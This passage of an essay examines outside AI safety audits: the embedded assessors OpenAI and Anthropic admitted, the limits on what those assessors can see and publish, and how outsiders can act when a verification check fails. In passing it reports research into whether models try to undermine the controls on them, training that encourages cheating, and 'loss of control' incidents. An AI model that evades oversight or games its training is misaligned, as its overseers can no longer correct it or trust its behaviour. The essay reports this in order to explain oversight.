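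OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one kind of training. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will examine the models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

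These arrangements give the assessors much more access than outsiders had before, including to unreleased models and training data, but less than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, as saying that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

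The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* also give the assessors some protection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. But none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

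Anthropic, the first to propose embedded evaluators, chose the consultancy Accenture and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had called for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential material but does not seek to approve whole reports.

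| What developers offer | Who does the checking | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Whether the account is consistent, and some tests on released models |
| Outside evaluation | A firm with access to the model | The published method, and some tests on released models |
| Embedded assessment | A firm the developer has agreed to admit | The report, and any stated limits on access |
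| White House accord | An external auditor or evaluator | Whether the company has appointed one |

None of these gives outsiders a formal specification of safe behaviour or a proof they can check on their own computers, and the companies don't claim otherwise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says such evaluations provide "additional evidence" for claims about a model. Evaluators told NPR that their tests often can't predict what a model will do in the real world. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Anthropic's FlashProve come closest to public checks. They can show which software or model handled a request, but not that its behaviour is safe.

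Auditors can still learn things that no current proof covers, such as whether a company ignored a warning or trained a model in a way that encouraged cheating. Their main weakness as a source of public trust is that the company decides whom to admit and what they see, so distrustful outsiders can't send their own auditor. Auditors also need enough time. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, although they thought the agents had much worse judgement than people.

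### When a check fails

An outsider who finds a failure can do more about it if other people can confirm it. If a proof checker rejects the gate's certificate, the outsider can publish the files and anyone can repeat the check. A voter who says that the machine printed the wrong name has no such evidence, and officials can't easily tell whether the machine failed or the voter is lying. The gate should therefore sign every verdict and every statement of a run's total. If it gave a customer and an inspector different signed totals for the same moment, the two signatures would prove that something was wrong without relying on the customer's word.

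Even solid evidence may not change the outcome. The German court found that the voting machines violated the constitution but did not order a new election, because it saw no sign that they had malfunctioned and gave priority to the stability of parliament. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* lists how to recover from an election that fails verification as an open problem. Switzerland had an easier choice because its voters could go back to postal ballots.

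The gate would need a similar fallback, agreed before anyone knows whom it will hurt. If every failed check stopped all jobs, a competitor could shut down the data centre by finding a harmless bug in a proof checker. If the gate kept running as usual until a court ruled, the operator could benefit from delay. A compromise would be to keep admitting small jobs and send large ones to human inspectors, while two laboratories that the operator did not choose have a week to repeat the check. If they confirmed the failure, the operator would lose the right to run the gate until it had repaired the fault and somebody had reviewed the affected decisions.

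An outsider with no key or vote can take the evidence to the press, a regulator, a court or a rival state that does have a key. AI companies already face consequences of this kind. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can bring penalties and force a company to hand over documents, but it is slow and may not recover every copy of a forbidden model that customers have downloaded.
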